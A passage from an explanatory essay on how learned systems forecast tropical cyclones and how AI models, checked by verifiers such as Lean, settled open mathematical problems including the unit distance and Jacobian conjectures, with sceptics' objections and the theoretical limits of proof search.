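| GenCast, trained only on ERA5 | 106 from 2021–2023 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 41 from 2025 | 78% |
| FGN | 41 from 2025 | about 90% |

The operational systems were trained further on the starting conditions of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. For the 2025 storms, FGN typically gave the cyclone's actual location about 2.5 times the probability density that the physical forecasts did. These scores leave out storms that too few of the forecasts predicted, but the learned systems also predicted the observed storms in 78% to 79% of their forecasts, compared with 66% for the physical system.

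FGN and the operational GenCast, however, underestimated peak winds for the first part of the forecast, while the physical system stayed within 10% of the reference data. ERA5, the reconstruction the learned systems were trained on, also underestimates the winds in cyclones. Their error apparently came from there, and the further training hadn't removed it.

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether the systems had learned that stronger winds go with lower pressure. After they corrected for the errors in strength, both operational systems reproduced this relationship. This is more surprising for FGN, because its training scored each variable and place separately and never directly rewarded it for getting the combination right.

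### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Cyclones in general are rare in ERA5 but not absent. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test with an earlier version of FourCastNet. They removed all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data and tested the model on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It still predicted ordinary weather about as well as before, but it couldn't accurately forecast these storms.

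They also trained versions on data that left out the strong storms from just one ocean region. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, presumably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So the model could forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to the strongest ones. The equations in a physical model don't depend on whether such a storm has occurred before, although the model's grid may be too coarse to represent it well.

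Unusual paths can cause similar problems. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a learned model from China, predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physical models were also better at forecasting record-breaking weather.

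Chalumeau and colleagues point out that much of this evidence concerns models that give a single forecast. The newer systems produce many forecasts and may do better. Their good results in 2025 don't settle this, because nobody removed comparable storms from their training data. Repeating Sun's experiment with FGN would be a more direct test.

### Problems without a score or a simulator

Go, proteins and weather all have regularities that a model can learn from a tiny share of the possible cases. Each also has a clear score: who won the game, how far the predicted atoms are from the measured ones, or how far the forecast was from the actual weather. Each has either plentiful data or a simulator that can produce more.

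Hassabis looks for these features when he chooses problems, so his successes aren't a random sample of problems with large search spaces. They refute the claim that a space of 10^170 positions or 10^300 shapes is too large for statistics and simulation, but they don't show how often the same methods would work when one of the features is missing.

A government that wants to predict the effect of a new constitution, for example, has only a few comparable cases and no accurate simulator of a country. It can't rerun the country's history millions of times, the way AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games of Go. Hassabis gives an example of a problem without a clear score when he asks whether an AI system could invent a game as elegant as Go, rather than only find new strategies in it, as AlphaGo did. A program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, but nobody knows how to write one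 that reliably measures elegance.

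## Mathematical proofs found by AI

Mathematics has as clear a measure of success as Go, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. It is a harder test than Go in other respects, because a proof can be any length and a system can't copy the answer to an open problem from its training text. In 2026 AI systems settled a large number of open problems, including the most famous one.

### The number of possible proofs

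If there are ten reasonable things to try at each step of a proof, there are 10^10 candidate proofs with ten steps and 10^100 with a hundred. A computer that had checked 10^18 candidates a second since the Big Bang would not yet have checked all those with 36 steps. Ten is a low estimate, since a step can introduce any number, set or function.

Exhaustive search has no general rule for when to stop either. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. It follows that no program can calculate, for every statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. Otherwise, a program could check every possible proof up to that length and decide whether the statement has a proof.

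Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, so a learned model can make many attempts. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that a proof takes 100 steps and that one wrong step makes it invalid.

| Chance of choosing each step correctly | Average number of attempts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (a random guess among ten) | 10^100 |
| 50% | 10^30 |
| 90% | 38,000 |
| 99% | 3 |

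A model that picks the right step 90% of the time can find the proof here by making repeated attempts and checking them with a verifier, but one that is right half the time would need too many attempts to be useful. Real problems are easier because many have more than one proof and a model can detect a mistake and go back.

### Lean as a verifier

The verifier is often Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so people can know that a proof is valid without understanding it.

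People still have to check the statement being proved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody formalised it without the words "greater than 2", an AI system could validly refute the statement by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes. Reviewers also look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions.

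AI systems sometimes produce valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. The site's records include such proofs, which it lists separately, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

Lean can also guide the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, introduced in 2024, works somewhat like AlphaZero. A network suggests the next steps of a proof, a search explores them, and Lean checks which attempts succeed, so the network can learn from them. In May 2026 a related system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But the best-known result of that month came from a system that did not work this way.

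### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. When neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 1, with 4 in horizontal and vertical directions and 8 in diagonal directions because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/65 gives 36 such points, and a spacing of 1/1,105 gives 108. But a grid that fine has more than a million points per square unit, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

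An internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model was a general-purpose one, and that the company did not train it specifically for mathematics or connect it to a program for searching through proof strategies. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof.

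In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) simplified and generalised the argument and published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation.

The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many richer systems of this kind, called number fields. The model's proof improves on the grid by moving to richer and richer systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* that the more obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one richer system, only leads back to Erdős's bound. If f measures the richness of the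 system, there are at most B^f points and at least A^f pairs, with A greater than B. If B were 100 and A were 110, the number of pairs would be at least n^1.02.

In Alon and colleagues' worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^-38. Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014, so doubling the number of points gives about 1% more pairs per point.

Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier work in number theory, but describe the use of ever richer systems as a new part of the argument. OpenAI published some of the model's chain of thought, which includes the idea that the enormous complexity of some algebraic examples might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and the conclusion that number fields deserved a closer look.

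Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks a person would have needed a lot of time to find this proof, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of carrying the grid over to number fields, and knowledge of a specialised branch of number theory. The model had broad technical knowledge and what he calls "superhuman levels of patience". Daniel Litt, also in the group, suspects that such solutions go unnoticed partly because mathematicians specialise so narrowly. If he is right, the search space was less difficult than it looked, and few people had searched the right part of it.

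### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed locally, meaning nearby points go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be reversed globally by another polynomial map.

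In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. If u stands for 1 + xy, the three new coordinates are

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map cannot be reversed because it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0).

Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check the counterexample, but it is much harder to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients would then have to vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to choose. Tao concludes that brute force was "highly unlikely" to find the map. If every coefficient is a whole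 number from −12 to 12, as in Alpöge's example, there are 25^360, or about 10^503, candidates.

Mathematicians later found a reason for the apparent miracle. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the two factors share no root, a small change doesn't mix up their roots, and one can still tell which root came from which factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The remaining step is to find a slice of the space of such pairs that polynomials can convert into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one exists, though he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

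Someone who had thought of this construction would have had far fewer than 10^503 candidates to consider. But the explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show how Claude found the map.

People contributed the question and checked the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. They verified the example in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean. Claude is unlikely to have read the answer somewhere. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the history of the conjecture a couple of days after the announcement. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

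The conjecture is now false in three or more dimensions, true in one, and still open in two.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about the zeros of a certain function, but it is equivalent to the statement that the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For x = 1 trillion, the square root is 1 million, and the error is about 38,000.

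Alpöge's proof with Claude builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero several times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians can detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knew how to do anything comparable with whole numbers.

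*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided the work to the right analogous situation, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could play the role of repeated zeros. Claude then suggested that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge found this astonishing and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out.

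The timeline in his statement runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Shortly before the proof appeared, Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved by 2050.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a day after its release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" that it was correct. Others soon shortened it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and some leading mathematicians have begun to understand it.

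Alpöge chose the approach, so the proof is less direct evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone. But he didn't yet fully understand the argument, so he couldn't have told Claude how to complete it.

### Successes and failures

The number of recent results makes them harder to explain as lucky exceptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. OpenAI's October release alone included results on 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics by one ranking, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi).

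These counts leave out the failures. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and released solutions to 372, a success rate of around 9%. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Zvi adds that an average solution took about three hours of computing and that OpenAI prompted the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". If the failed attempts also averaged three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every problem solved.

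Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed to solve, and that it published the model's reasoning for only ten of those it solved. Researchers therefore can't yet compare the two groups to learn why the model solved some problems and not others.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test of five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. OpenAI's October figure isn't directly comparable, because it came from an unreleased model working on different problems. But the test shows that a publicly available model could solve some open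 problems without guidance, though it could not solve most of the hard ones within that budget.

### Whether the successes are mostly lucky guesses

Some sceptics argue that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* says that a counterexample takes a single object and "permission to keep guessing", while a proof has to cover every case.

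The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who examined the unit distance result, took this idea seriously. He at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He felt "a big relief" the next morning when he learned that it was a disproof, which the model might have found through patience and trial and error. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers observed that nearly all the most famous AI results so far were counterexamples, though he added that models could also prove difficult statements.

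He also showed that the distinction is not sharp. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The negation of this theorem is that for every number N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov found an N for which this fails, so formally he found a counterexample to the negation. Nobody would describe his proof that way, because the hard part was proving the result for all large odd numbers.

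The same is true of the unit distance result. Erdős's conjecture concerns growth as n increases without limit, so no finite set of points can refute it. The model had to describe infinitely many arrangements and prove that they work. "Keep guessing" better describes the Jacobian result, where one map was enough, but random guessing among 10^503 candidates would still have been hopeless.

Later results have weakened the argument further, because the AI results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture are both proofs.

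### New combinations of known ideas

Another sceptical view is that AI only recombines what people have already written. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorts the advances up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. 72news.ru (2026) reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

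In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Gowers recalls that AI models at first often "solved" Erdős problems by finding answers already in the literature. He revised his view of the models when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

Recombination is also a large search problem, because combinations of techniques, like combinations of language skills, far outnumber the techniques. Frequencies in existing text can suggest which techniques often go together, but can't by themselves establish that an unusual combination works. The number theory in the unit distance proof, for example, rarely appeared alongside questions about points in the plane. The results therefore refute the claim that a system trained on text can only repeat it, but not the weaker claim that such systems depend on human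 mathematics. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but nobody has shown a system that developed modern number theory from the axioms by itself.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, asks in *Slopocalypse* whether OpenAI's model got some of its October proofs from mathematicians' private work. If it did, those proofs would be poor evidence of discovery. Private work can't easily explain the unit distance disproof, though, since most experts believed the conjecture and the disproof surprised the nine mathematicians who studied it. Woit also objects that some of the October proofs were wrong, and OpenAI has withdrawn a few papers. Such errors are a reason to use a verifier, and they don't affect the results that Lean has checked.

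These results fit the view that statistics in the broad sense, together with a verifier, is enough for at least some research mathematics. They are also what we would expect if training produces general methods of reasoning, so they don't favour one account of what the model does internally. The verifier's role also varied. The unit distance model received no step-by-step corrections from Lean, so it had to select which lines of thought to pursue without that feedback.

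A verifier such as Lean can check an answer but can't help choose a worthwhile question. *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician's essay in Nautilus, gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. The essay argues that current models wouldn't have known to ask the questions that led to it. This prediction is hard to test because Lean has no way to score a question.

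### Theorems that still apply

These results are consistent with the worst-case theorems. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n steps, where n is part of the input, is NP-hard in any standard system of mathematics. That limit applies to methods that work for every statement, whereas OpenAI's model solved 372 problems that people had chosen and failed on roughly ten times as many.

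People tend to choose mathematical problems that are short, connected to other results, and suggested by some pattern, and all of these features can help a model find a proof. Most true statements lack them. For example, if a string consists of a million random bits, almost certainly no program shorter than 990,000 bits produces it. But Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a consistent formal system can't prove a statement of this kind beyond a fixed limit on program length, and for the usual axioms of mathematics that limit is far below 990,000 bits. There are almost 2^1,000,000 true statements like this about strings of a million bits, and neither a person nor an AI system can prove any of them from those axioms.
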